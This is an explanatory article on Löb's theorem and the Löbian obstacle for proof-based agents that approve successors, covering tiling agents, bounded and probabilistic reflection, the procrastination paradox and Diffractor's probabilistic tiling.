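# Diffractor's "A Loophole for Self-Applicative Soundness" and the Löbian obstacle

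## Why a formal agent cannot prove that its own reasoning is sound

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, sets strict limits on how far a system that reasons by formal proof can show that its own reasoning is sound. These limits also matter when such a system builds a new system or rewrites itself, and must decide whether to rely on proofs that the new version will find. Diffractor's *A Loophole for Self-Applicative Soundness* (2018) is a short LessWrong forum post on this problem.

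A theory has self-applicative soundness when it proves that everything it proves is true. The obstacle is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955 to answer a question Leon Henkin raised in 1952 about a sentence that states its own provability. In *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, remarked in passing that an inability to trust a proof system of one's own form "may be an issue for self-modifying AIs". According to *Löb's theorem*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, the problem was a major focus of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, from about 2011 to 2016. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave the problem its standard form in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

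### Theories, proofs and soundness

A formal theory is a language together with axioms and rules of inference, all precise enough that a computer can check whether a given text is a proof. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, counting up by one, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. PA is strong enough to describe its own proofs. Every string of symbols can be given a code number, much as a computer stores a page of text as one long number, so every proof has a code number and checking the proof becomes a calculation.

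The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* starts from a formula that holds of two numbers x and y when x codes a proof of the sentence that y codes. PA can settle by calculation whether the formula holds for any two particular numbers. Putting "there is an x" in front of the formula turns it into the provability predicate. The arithmetical formula □φ means "there is a proof of φ in this theory", and its bounded version, □ₙφ, means "there is a proof of φ of at most n symbols". Only finitely many texts have n symbols or fewer, so a long enough search decides □ₙφ. A search can confirm □φ by finding a proof, but it can never refute □φ, because a proof might still exist beyond the point the search has reached.

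A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. If PA proved a contradiction, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1, so the formula ¬□(0 = 1) expresses PA's consistency. Soundness is the stronger condition that everything PA proves is true. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, so PA's soundness cannot be written directly as "every provable sentence is true". Logicians instead use the soundness schema, the collection of all statements □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ"), one for each sentence φ.

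### Löb's theorem

Anyone who accepts PA's axioms as true of the numbers will accept every instance of the soundness schema. PA itself cannot prove most of them. Löb's theorem states exactly where the limit lies:

**If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.**

The theorem also holds for every theory that contains PA and whose axioms a computer can recognise. Its proof rests on three facts about □, the derivability conditions:

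- **D1.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. The proof of φ has some code number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ.
- **D2.** PA proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Given a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ, one joins them and adds χ as a last line.
- **D3.** PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is D1 again, but carried out inside PA. The full argument takes about a dozen pages of routine work.

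The proof also uses a sentence that refers to itself, constructed with the diagonal lemma, which is also used to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorems. For any property of code numbers that PA can express, the lemma gives a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code number has that property. Applying the lemma to the property "if the sentence with this number is provable, then φ" gives a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ.

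*The Unprovability of Consistency* compares Löb's argument with Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then Santa Claus exists, by what S states. We have now shown that if S is true, Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument uses "provable" in place of "true", and because PA can express provability, the result is a theorem instead of a paradox.

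Suppose, then, that PA proves □φ → φ for some particular φ. Every line below is a theorem of PA.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ), from step 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from step 2 by D1.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from step 3 by D2.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from step 4 by D2.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
7. □ψ → □φ, from steps 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, the assumption.
9. □ψ → φ, from steps 7 and 8.
10. ψ, from steps 1 and 9.
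11. □ψ, from step 10 by D1.
12. φ, from steps 9 and 11.

Steps 1 to 7 hold for any φ. The assumption enters only at step 8, and four steps later we have a proof of φ. Apart from that assumption, the argument uses only ordinary propositional logic, the self-referential sentence and the three derivability conditions. A theory or notion of proof that avoids Löb's theorem must therefore lack at least one of these, and the step that fails shows which one.

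Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem by taking φ to be 0 = 1. PA refutes 0 = 1, so □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. It follows that a consistent theory can still be unsound. If PA is consistent, it cannot refute □(0 = 1), so adding □(0 = 1) to PA as an axiom gives a consistent theory. But that axiom is false, because PA does not prove 0 = 1.

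PA proves an instance □φ → φ of the soundness schema only when it already proves φ. For example, it proves "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 4" only because it proves 2 + 2 = 4, and the implication follows from that alone.

The difficulty comes from the words "there is a proof" in the statement "if there is a proof of φ, then φ", written □φ → φ. As *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) recounts, Gödel noticed in 1938, in work unpublished until 1995, that for every particular number m, PA proves "if m codes a proof of φ, then φ". If m does code a proof of φ, PA proves φ by that very proof. If it does not, PA verifies this by calculation, and the conditional holds trivially. But these separate proofs do not combine into a single proof that covers every number, which □φ → φ requires.

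Andrew Critch, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded resources. Real machines have limited time and memory, which limits the length of their proofs, but this may not be enough to avoid the theorem.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's deliberately simple model, an agent has a theory T, which contains PA and a description of the agent's surroundings, and a goal described by the sentence G. The agent takes an action only when it has found a proof in T that the action achieves G, and it doesn't use probabilities or rules of thumb.

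Now suppose that one of the agent's possible actions is to build a successor, either another agent or a later version of itself. The successor uses the same theory T, the same goal G and the same rule for acting. To approve it, the parent must prove in T that building it achieves G. For example, the parent might be an agent on Earth designing the controller of a Mars rover, where G is the rover's safe arrival at a certain crater. The controller will work out the route after landing, with far more time to compute than the parent has, so the parent cannot say in advance which route it will choose. The parent has to argue in general that whatever the controller does will be good, because it will take only actions that it has proved good.

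Take any action b that is open to the successor, and let B be the sentence "the successor takes action b". The parent can read the successor's program, so it can prove

B → □(B → G).

In words, if the successor takes action b, then there is a proof in T that this action achieves the goal. What the parent wants is B → G, that the action really does achieve the goal. To get from one to the other it needs

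□(B → G) → (B → G),

and this is the instance of the soundness schema for the sentence B → G. The parent needs such an instance for every action the successor might take, since it does not know which one the successor will prove good.

Löb's theorem applies to each of these instances. If T proves □(B → G) → (B → G), then T already proves B → G, without relying on the successor's reasoning. So the parent can approve the successor only if it can prove, for every action the successor might take, that the action achieves the goal. For the rover, this means proving every possible route safe before launch, which would make the controller's reasoning unnecessary. The Löbian obstacle is that an agent that acts only on proofs cannot approve a successor that reasons in the same theory, except where the successor's reasoning is not needed.

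The parent cannot prove a stronger successor's theory sound either. If that theory contains all of T, then every proof in T is also a proof in the stronger theory, so proving the stronger theory sound would also prove T sound. An agent of this kind therefore cannot approve an improvement to its own mathematics, even though such an improvement is one of the more obvious reasons for an agent to rewrite itself.

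If the designer adds the missing statements as axioms, so that T contains the soundness schema for T itself with the new axioms included, then by Löb's theorem T proves the corresponding φ for every instance of the schema. T therefore proves 0 = 1 and everything else, including "this action achieves G" for every action on the list. The agent then accepts its successors indiscriminately, because its rule no longer excludes anything.

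James Payor gives a small example of the same collapse in *Working through a small tiling result*. A bot counts as good if it takes a piece of chocolate and admits only good successors. Suppose a bot takes the chocolate and admits any successor for which it finds a proof of goodness. Proving that this bot is good requires showing that every bot with a proof of goodness is in fact good. But one candidate successor refuses chocolate, so by definition it is not good. For that candidate, the claim reduces to "if a falsehood is provable, then the falsehood holds", and by Löb's theorem a theory that proves this also proves the falsehood. Payor attributes the problem to the agent looking for one proof, of some fixed length, that would have to guarantee all future proofs of any length.

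The parent has this trouble with the successor's proofs but not with its own, because it acts when it finds a proof that an action is good, without needing the statement that its proofs are reliable. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* describes this using metalogical belief, which is belief about a logic that is not a theorem of that logic. Any agent that confidently applies its own reasoning must hold such a belief in the soundness of that reasoning. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, the belief amounts to the rule for acting. However, the rule describes how the agent behaves and gives T no new premise, so a proof in T about the successor cannot use it.

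Letting the parent act on a proof of "if T is sound, then building this successor achieves G" does not remove the problem if the successor does the same. An agent that acts on such conditional proofs has in effect adopted the soundness of T as a further axiom, so it reasons in a theory stronger than T. A successor that follows the same rule also reasons in the stronger theory. The parent then needs the soundness of that stronger theory, which the further axiom does not supply.

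### Descending trust

Under the obstacle, a parent agent can approve only a successor that reasons in a weaker theory than its own, because its theory can prove the weaker one sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff examine what happens when an agent relies on this, and they also propose ways around the obstacle.

Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ together with the soundness schema for Tₖ, which consists of all statements "if Tₖ proves φ, then φ". If PA is sound, then so is every theory in the series. By Löb's theorem, none of them proves its own soundness, but each proves the soundness of all the earlier ones.

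An agent that uses T₃ considers a successor that uses T₂ and acts only when T₂ proves that the action achieves G. The parent approves because "if T₂ proves B → G, then B → G" is one of its axioms. This argument covers anything the successor may do, including building its own successors. For the same reason, the agent with T₂ approves one with T₁, and the agent with T₁ approves one with T₀. The agent with T₀ cannot approve a successor that uses any of these theories, because it has no soundness schema for them. An agent that begins with T₃ therefore gets three generations of successors.

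Each generation can also prove less than the one before. For example, a program might search through all proofs in T₂ and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. An agent with T₃ can prove that the program will never halt, because T₃ proves the soundness of T₂ and hence its consistency. Its successor, with T₂, cannot prove this, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The successor therefore could not use a plan that depended on the result, even though the original agent could.

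*Tiling Agents*, a reference page on LessWrong, describes the case researchers hoped for, in which an agent generates successors that share its design, and these generate successors in turn, with trust preserved at each step. They call this tiling, after the way identical tiles cover a floor. The descending series of agents does not tile, because no two of its members use the same theory.

An agent that starts with T₁₀₀₀ can have a thousand generations of successors, which might be enough for some purposes. But in this model, an agent that reviews its own program and decides to keep it is also approving a successor, its later self. If it does this every second and each approval uses up one level, a thousand levels last less than seventeen minutes. An agent with T₀ could still approve a successor that uses only finitely many of PA's axioms, because PA proves the soundness of any such fragment.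 This adds some weaker theories below T₀, but each successor must still use a weaker theory than its predecessor.

Starting above all the numbered levels does not help either. *The Unprovability of Consistency* describes how logicians extend a similar series, built by adding consistency statements, past the finite stages. They combine all the theories so far into one, add a statement about the result, and continue through the ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite. The same can be done with soundness. Let T_ω be the union of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. An agent with T_ω can approve a successor with any of the numbered theories, because T_ω contains the soundness schema for each of them, but it cannot approve one with T_ω itself. It must therefore choose a particular Tₖ for its first successor, after which only k generations remain. Starting from a higher ordinal allows more such choices,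 but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every chain of successors built this way is finite too.

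## What a theory can safely say about its own soundness

By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory that contains PA cannot prove every instance of □φ → φ, where □ is its own provability predicate. It can prove weaker statements about its own proofs, and some weaker theories can prove things about themselves that PA cannot prove about itself. Any method by which an agent trusts its own proofs has to stay within these limits.

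### Soundness for proofs of limited length

For each sentence φ and each number n, PA proves □ₙφ → φ. The reasoning is the same as for Gödel's result about a single code number. If some string of at most n symbols is a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and therefore the implication. If there is no such string, PA proves ¬□ₙφ by a finite check of all the strings, and the implication again follows. Löb's argument does not carry over to a fixed n because condition D2 fails, since joining two proofs of n symbols gives a longer proof.

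The search takes a lot of computation. With 50 symbols in the language, there are about 10¹⁷ strings of at most ten symbols. A computer that checks a billion strings a second would take about three years to check them all, and each further symbol multiplies the time by 50. Ten symbols are hardly enough to state a useful sentence, let alone prove it. The search would also be pointless for an agent considering a successor, since the agent would find every proof of that length that the successor could find.

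As with Gödel's result, the separate proofs do not combine into one. Since φ does not mention n, a single proof that □ₙφ → φ holds for every n would amount to a proof of □φ → φ. PA can prove that each implication has a proof, but it would have to assume its own soundness to conclude that they are all true.

### How long the proofs must be

When φ is 0 = 1, the implication □ₙφ → φ means that no PA proof of at most n symbols derives a contradiction. This bounded consistency statement is called Con(n). Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether theories can prove their own Con(n) with proofs of length at most polynomial in n. Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that a wide class of theories can (Freund and Pakhomov, *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, 2017).

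The short proofs use a partial truth predicate, a formula that defines truth for sentences up to a certain complexity. A formula of moderate length is enough, because a proof of n symbols contains only sentences of at most n symbols. PA can then prove that the axioms among these sentences are true, that the rules of inference preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. For n = 100, an exhaustive search would cover about 10¹⁷⁰ strings, while a proof whose length grew as, for example, n³ would have about a million symbols.

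An agent needs soundness, not just consistency, but for proofs of bounded length, soundness follows from consistency. Adding ¬φ to PA as an axiom gives a theory that can prove, in length polynomial in n, that it has no proof of a contradiction with up to slightly more than n symbols. If PA had a proof of φ with at most n symbols, the enlarged theory would have such a proof of a contradiction, because ¬φ is one of its axioms. So the enlarged theory proves that PA has no such proof of φ. PA therefore proves ¬φ → ¬□ₙφ, which is equivalent to □ₙφ → φ.

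In propositional logic, which has no quantifiers, a single statement can even cover all formulas at once, because a formula's truth under a given assignment can be calculated. Pudlák (2020) notes in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* that Extended Frege, a standard propositional proof system, has polynomial-length proofs of its own soundness for proofs up to a given length.

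Such proofs also have a minimum length. Friedman showed that a consistent theory's proofs of its own Con(n) have at least n^ε symbols, for some constant ε > 0. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reports an improvement to the order of n/log² n for one proof system. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) derives Gödel's second theorem from Friedman's bound. If a theory proved Con(n) for all n in one general proof, substituting a particular n would give a proof with about log n symbols, because n can be written in binary with about that many. For large n, this is shorter than the bound allows.

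The proof of □ₙφ → φ therefore gets longer as n, the maximum length of the proofs it covers, increases. Suppose an agent can write proofs of at most N symbols. It can approve a successor with a limit of n symbols only if the proof of □ₙφ → φ fits into N symbols. If this proof takes n² symbols, an agent with a limit of a million can approve a successor with a limit of a thousand, which can approve one with a limit of about thirty. The known lower bounds are smaller than n, so they do not imply such a decline.

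Even bounded trust in a successor may be infeasible if the successor uses a stronger theory. Pudlák conjectures that a theory S has no polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for S + Con(S), which is S with its own consistency added as an axiom. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) contrasts the short proofs a theory has of its own bounded consistency with the long proofs it is conjectured to need for that of the next theory.

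For some extensions, however, short proofs of bounded consistency exist. Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, considers theories S that have finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences of their own objects. Monroe shows that if Elementary Arithmetic, a weak fragment of PA, proves "if S is consistent, then so is S + φ", then S has polynomial-length proofs that S + φ has no proof of a contradiction with up to n symbols. This theorem does not cover PA, which has infinitely many axioms, but Freund and Pakhomov found that PA has such proofs for its extension by "slow consistency", a weakened consistency statement that PA still cannot prove.

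Monroe conjectures that his condition is necessary as well as sufficient when φ is true. Nobody has shown that any true extension lacks polynomial-length proofs of this kind. Showing this would prove NP ≠ coNP, an open conjecture in complexity theory that implies P ≠ NP.

These proofs are useful only to someone who accepts the theory they are written in. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a sceptic who doubts PA but accepts some weaker system. Pudlák and others conjecture that in weaker systems, the length of proofs of PA's bounded consistency grows faster than any polynomial in the bound. If so, any such proof short enough for the sceptic to read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

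### One proof for every limit

A parent might want a single argument that covers successors with any search limit k. Here Critch's result in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* applies. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "the successor with search limit k chooses a safe route". Let f be an increasing computable function, and write n for f(k). The theorem is:

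**If PA proves that □ₙp(k) → p(k) for all k above some k₁, then there is a k₂ such that PA proves p(k) for all k above k₂.**

Let E(m) be the maximum number of symbols PA needs to prove that a sentence has a proof of m symbols when it does have one. The function f must grow fast enough that f(k) eventually exceeds E(c · log k) for every constant c. The logarithm appears because writing the number k takes about log k symbols, so turning a general proof with k as a variable into a proof about one particular k adds about log k symbols. Löb's argument requires PA to prove that this short proof exists. If f(k) symbols are enough for that, the argument still works with a length attached to each box. Since checking a proof takes time polynomial in its length, E can be a polynomial, and then f(k) = k and f(k) = √k both grow fast enough.

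A parent with one proof of □ₙp(k) → p(k) for all k therefore gains nothing from it when k is large, because it can already prove p(k) without relying on the successor's reasoning. If it had such a proof for every statement p(k), it would have one for false statements too, and its theory would be inconsistent. The theorem does not affect a parent that has a separate proof for each limit, though these proofs must grow longer as the limit rises.

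The same theorem implies that some programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One such program, FairBot, can read its opponent's program and cooperates if it finds a proof, within its search limit, that the opponent will cooperate. Let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate. If p(k) has a short enough proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so □ₙp(k) → p(k) holds for every k. By the theorem, two FairBots with a large enough limit cooperate. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls that acquaintances had expected this of bounded agents but that he had seen no satisfactory proof. He concludes that infinite computing power is not what causes Löbian behaviour.

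### Truth without a known program

The diagonal lemma constructs Löb's self-referential sentence from a property of code numbers. A theory could instead refer to its own theorems through a basic symbol of its language, without specifying the program that generates them. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander 2020) studies families of theories that do this. Each theory T in a family has its own operator, which a formula can use to express that φ follows from T without mentioning any code for T. Alexander calls the theories true if their axioms hold for the ordinary natural numbers when each operator is interpreted as entailment from its theory.

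Given some mild further axioms, a theory T cannot be true if it states both that it is true and exactly which program generates its theorems. T states its truth with the axioms "if φ follows from T, then φ", and its program with axioms saying that φ follows from T exactly when program number e outputs φ. T therefore proves "if program e outputs φ, then φ". If program e does generate T's theorems, this is the soundness schema in arithmetical form, so T proves 0 = 1 by Löb's theorem. If it does not, T's axioms about its program are false.

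Reinhardt conjectured, and Carlson proved, that an idealised truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it runs some program, provided it does not know which program. Alexander showed that such a machine can know its exact program if it does not have to know that it is truthful.

The 2020 paper extends both results to ordered families of theories. In one kind of family, every theory states the exact program of every theory, including itself, but asserts the truth only of the theories below it. This resembles the descending series T₃, T₂, T₁. In the other kind, each theory also asserts its own truth, but states exact programs only for the theories below it.

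The second arrangement does not help a parent build a copy of itself. The parent writes the copy's program, so it knows that program exactly, and to approve the copy it must prove "if this program outputs φ, then φ". The program generates the parent's own theorems, so Löb's theorem applies whether or not the parent recognises the program as its own.

Alexander's explicit constructions need an order in which every descending path is finite, but he also proves that some orders with endless descending paths have true families of both kinds. In such a family, one theory can contain a statement that a second is true, the second can contain a statement that a third is true, and so on without end. The proof is nonconstructive, so it gives a designer no example to build from. The result fails if the language has a predicate for computable ordinals (those a program can represent) and the theories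 include basic facts about them.

### Arithmetic without growth

Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, constructs consistent theories that prove their own consistency. Any theory α that a computer can list will prove its own consistency if we add the self-referential axiom "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from α together with this axiom". If α contains PA, the resulting theory is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. Willard found weaker theories that stay consistent when this axiom is added.

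These theories replace addition and multiplication with seven operations whose results never exceed their largest input, among them subtraction, division and the logarithm. They can still use subtraction to express that z is the sum of x and y, but they need not prove that every two numbers have a sum. They still prove PA's theorems of the form "every number has this property", rewritten with the new operations, as long as a bounded search can check the property for each number. They lose the general guarantee that larger numbers exist, which Löb's argument depends on because two proofs joined together have a larger code number than either one.

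Which assumptions a theory must give up to prove its own consistency depends on the kind of proof the consistency claim covers. If the claim covers ordinary proofs, a Willard theory cannot assume that every number has a successor, or that sums and products always exist. It can assume that sums always exist if the claim covers only cut-free proofs, which may not establish a lemma and then apply it. This restriction is severe, because removing the lemmas from a proof can lengthen it beyond any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

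Theories of this kind cannot be much stronger. Pudlák proved that no consistent extension of Robinson's Q proves its own consistency for ordinary proofs, and Q is too weak to prove even that x + y = y + x. Theories that keep multiplication can still prove partial versions of their own consistency. Edward Nelson showed that Q proves there is no cut-free proof of 0 = 1 whose code number lies in a certain collection. Q proves that each particular number is in the collection and that whenever n is in it, so is n + 1, but Q lacks the induction needed to conclude that the collection contains every number.

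Georg Kreisel objected that in a theory as weak as Q, the usual consistency formula does not express consistency, because the theory cannot prove basic properties of proofs. This objection would also count against Willard's theories. Visser (2026) rejects it in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, because the formula can keep its meaning as a statement about the natural numbers whichever theory proves it. Even so, a Willard theory assumes its own consistency as an axiom, so the reason to believe it is consistent comes from Willard's separate proof that adding the axiom does not make the theory inconsistent.

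Willard's theories also prove a limited form of soundness called the tangibility reflection principle. In one version, a number x is tangible if some number is at least x + 2. Every number is tangible in ordinary arithmetic, but these theories cannot prove that. Under this principle, if Ψ is provable, then Ψ holds when its claims about all numbers are restricted to numbers up to any tangible x. If Ψ has the form "some number has property P", where a bounded search can check P, the restriction changes nothing, so the theory proves □Ψ → Ψ in full.

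For the Mars rover, "the rover reaches the crater at some time" has this form if a bounded search can check whether the rover has arrived at a given time. The parent could rely on a proof of "the rover never tips over" only up to tangible times, because that statement does not have this form. Willard shows that even theories without addition, multiplication or successor cannot prove their own full soundness for all such universal statements. A parent using one of his theories also could not prove that every number has a square, so it could not prove in general that a program needing x² steps on input x will finish.

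## Other ways for an agent to trust its successors

The descending series of theories runs out because each agent must give its successor a theory lower in the series. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper and related work by Benja Fallenstein, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contain two constructions that allow endless chains of successors. Both limit what a parent can conclude from its successor's proofs.

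### Endless chains of trust

Parametric polymorphism uses the same theory for every generation. It extends PA with a constant κ, which stands for some natural number without specifying which. For each formula φ(κ), the theory has the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ means provability in this same theory. In words, unless κ is zero, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. These axioms hold whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they claim nothing. If they hold when κ is 5, then all the theory's theorems hold when κ is 5, and this is what the axioms claim when κ is 6. The same step leads from any number to the next.

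An agent can use this theory if its goal has the form "nothing goes wrong in the next κ steps". Suppose it hands control to a successor that uses the same theory and the same rule, but starts counting one step later. The successor will act only on a proof that nothing goes wrong in the κ steps after the handover. By the axiom, the first agent can conclude that nothing goes wrong in the first κ − 1 of those steps. Together with the step before the handover, that makes the κ steps it had to prove safe. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the theory proves its own consistency only on the condition that κ > 0, which it cannot prove.

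The other construction is an endless sequence of theories S₀, S₁, S₂, …, each of which proves that the next is consistent. One way to build it uses ZFC, the standard theory of sets, which is much stronger than PA. Each Sₙ is PA plus the axiom "if no number up to n codes a ZFC proof of 0 = 1, then Sₙ₊₁ is consistent". If ZFC is consistent, PA can verify the condition for each n by calculation, so Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent.

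If ZFC is consistent, then every Sₙ is consistent and every extra axiom is true. This needs proof because each axiom depends on the next, so they might all be false together. Suppose first that ZFC were inconsistent. From some n onwards the condition would fail and the extra axiom would be vacuously true, so those theories would be as sound as PA. Working backwards one theory at a time, all the earlier ones would be consistent too. ZFC can carry out this argument, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, every Sₙ is consistent. If some Sₙ were in fact inconsistent, ZFC could verify that as well and would therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent theory can do.

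An agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can trust that theory's proofs of statements such as "the rover never tips over", provided that a calculation can check the rover's state at any given time. If the theory proved such a statement and it were false, the theory would also prove the counterexample by calculation and so contradict itself. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one consistent, to let an agent justify an unlimited number of rewrites.

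### The procrastination paradox

Neither construction gives a parent the same trust in a proof that the rover will reach the crater at some time. Fallenstein and Soares explain why a method that did so without restriction would be dangerous. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed but does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in the same situation at the next step. The agent reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it concludes that it can wait. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

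In the formal version, the agent's fallback action is to press the button, and it departs from this only when it has a proof that another action is at least as good. An agent whose theory contains its own soundness schema can prove that waiting is at least as good, so it waits forever. An agent that uses ZFC cannot complete the proof, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Löbian obstacle protects the ZFC agent from the paradox, and that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

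Using a different theory at each step does not help if each theory contains the full soundness schema for the next. Every agent could then prove that some later agent will press the button, but none would press it, so all their theories would have proved something false. The sequence S₀, S₁, S₂ avoids this because agents using it do not trust their successors' proofs that something will happen eventually.

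An agent can still pursue a goal of this kind if it values later results less. Fallenstein and Soares give each time step a weight, and the weights have a finite sum. The steps after any time t can then contribute at most the remaining weight. "This action is worth at least as much as the fallback" now means that, for every pair of times t and t′, the action's utility up to t plus all the weight remaining after t is at least the fallback's utility up to t′. A calculation can check each pair, so the claim has the form that the sequence of theories can handle. If pressing the button is worth less with each step of delay, the agent also has a reason not to wait.

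The paradox can arise without proofs. A reflective oracle answers whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if the program calls the oracle. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way. In *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, each agent presses the button unless the oracle reports a probability above zero that a later agent will. If nobody ever presses it, that probability is zero, so the oracle may answer yes every time, and those answers keep every agent from pressing.

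### Probabilities in place of truth

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed that an agent should describe its own beliefs by probability instead of truth. No consistent theory of this strength can define truth for all its own sentences, but Yudkowsky explains in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that it can contain a symbol P for the probabilities it assigns to them. Christiano's reflection principle is:

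**If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.**

An agent that assigns φ a probability of 0.7 is therefore certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and likewise for any narrower interval around 0.7. The principle does not make the agent certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

This small imprecision avoids a contradiction. An example is the sentence "the agent assigns this sentence a probability below 30%". If the agent knew that it assigned 29%, it would know that the sentence was true, and if it knew that it assigned 30%, it would know that the sentence was false. Under Christiano's principle, the agent assigns the sentence 30% but remains unsure whether its own probability is very slightly below that, which it considers about 30% likely. A fixed-point theorem shows that a consistent assignment of this kind exists for all sentences at once, but gives no way to compute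 it.

Yudkowsky wrote that the result did not yet resolve the Löbian obstacle, and that resolving it would require a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent. A year later, Fallenstein and Soares reported that the system suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found another problem with using these probabilities to make decisions. Let G be the sentence "G has a probability below 10%", which gets a probability of 10%. Action A pays 10 if G is false and 0 if G is true, while action B always pays 5. A should be worth 9. But if the agent is certain that it will choose B, the reflection principle doesn't limit the probability of G given that the agent chooses A. That probability can be above one half, which makes A look worse than B. The agent then chooses B, as it was certain it would,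 and never learns that it was wrong about A.

### Belief outside the logic

In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* (2021), Morgan Rogers argued that the logic needs no repair. A belief that T is sound concerns the relation between T's formulas and the world, and since T does not describe that relation, the belief should not be among T's axioms. Rogers saw no reason an agent should not hold this metalogical belief about another agent's proofs in T as well as its own. A parent agent could then leave the proving to a subordinate with more computing power.

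Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that T together with this belief amounts to a stronger theory T′, and that the parent would need the soundness of T′ to trust a copy of itself.

Rogers replied that the parent needs only the soundness of T. Both agents may hold the belief, as long as they accept only proofs in T. Rogers also rejected any definition of trust under which an agent fails to trust itself, because such an agent would waste time second-guessing its decisions.

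Demski answered that if only the successor has to keep to proofs in T, it is weaker than its parent, as in the descending series. If the parent has to keep to them too, it cannot prove in T that handing over is a good idea, and the obstacle returns. Rogers considered whether a successor will act well on its proofs to be a separate problem, but the designer of the Mars rover faces both problems at once. The parent could check a finished proof line by line, but it has to approve the controller before the controller has found any proofs.

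Demski later conceded that he had been too stubborn in insisting on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable. But Rogers did not describe the decision rule Demski had asked for from the start, by which the parent would approve the controller.

### Trust in one's own later estimates

Diffractor's *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018) specifies a decision rule. At each step, the agent chooses the pair with the highest expected utility, consisting of an action and the program that will make the next choice. Its probabilities could come from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. The algorithm sets these probabilities like prices in a market where simple trading programs bet on the statements, so that no such program can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

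Diffractor makes four assumptions:

- **Abstract and concrete estimates agree.** If the agent is going to take action 4, it must expect the same utility from "I take whatever action I choose" as from "I take action 4". An agent that ignores what its choice reveals about a predictor can fail this. When it plays matching pennies against a perfect predictor, it may value heads and tails at 0.5 each, yet expect 0 from playing.
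- **The environment is fair.** An action and a choice of successor must be worth the same whether the agent or some other program selects them.
- **The agent can copy other programs' moves.** Suppose the environment rewards a dance whose steps the agent only half remembers. It would gain by turning itself into a program that knows the dance, unless it can compute that program's next move and make the move itself.
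- **The agent trusts its later estimates.** Given that it will take a certain action at the next step, its present estimate of utility must equal the estimate it expects to have then.

If these assumptions hold at every step, an expected-utility maximiser that keeps its design when there is a tie will go on choosing maximisers as its successors forever. Suppose it preferred some other program as its successor. A maximiser at the next step could compute that program's move and copy it, and fairness means that the move is worth no less when the maximiser makes it. The maximiser would therefore do at least as well by its own estimate. By the fourth assumption, the present agent accepts that estimate, so it has no reason to prefer the other program. The agent never has to predict which move its successor will make.

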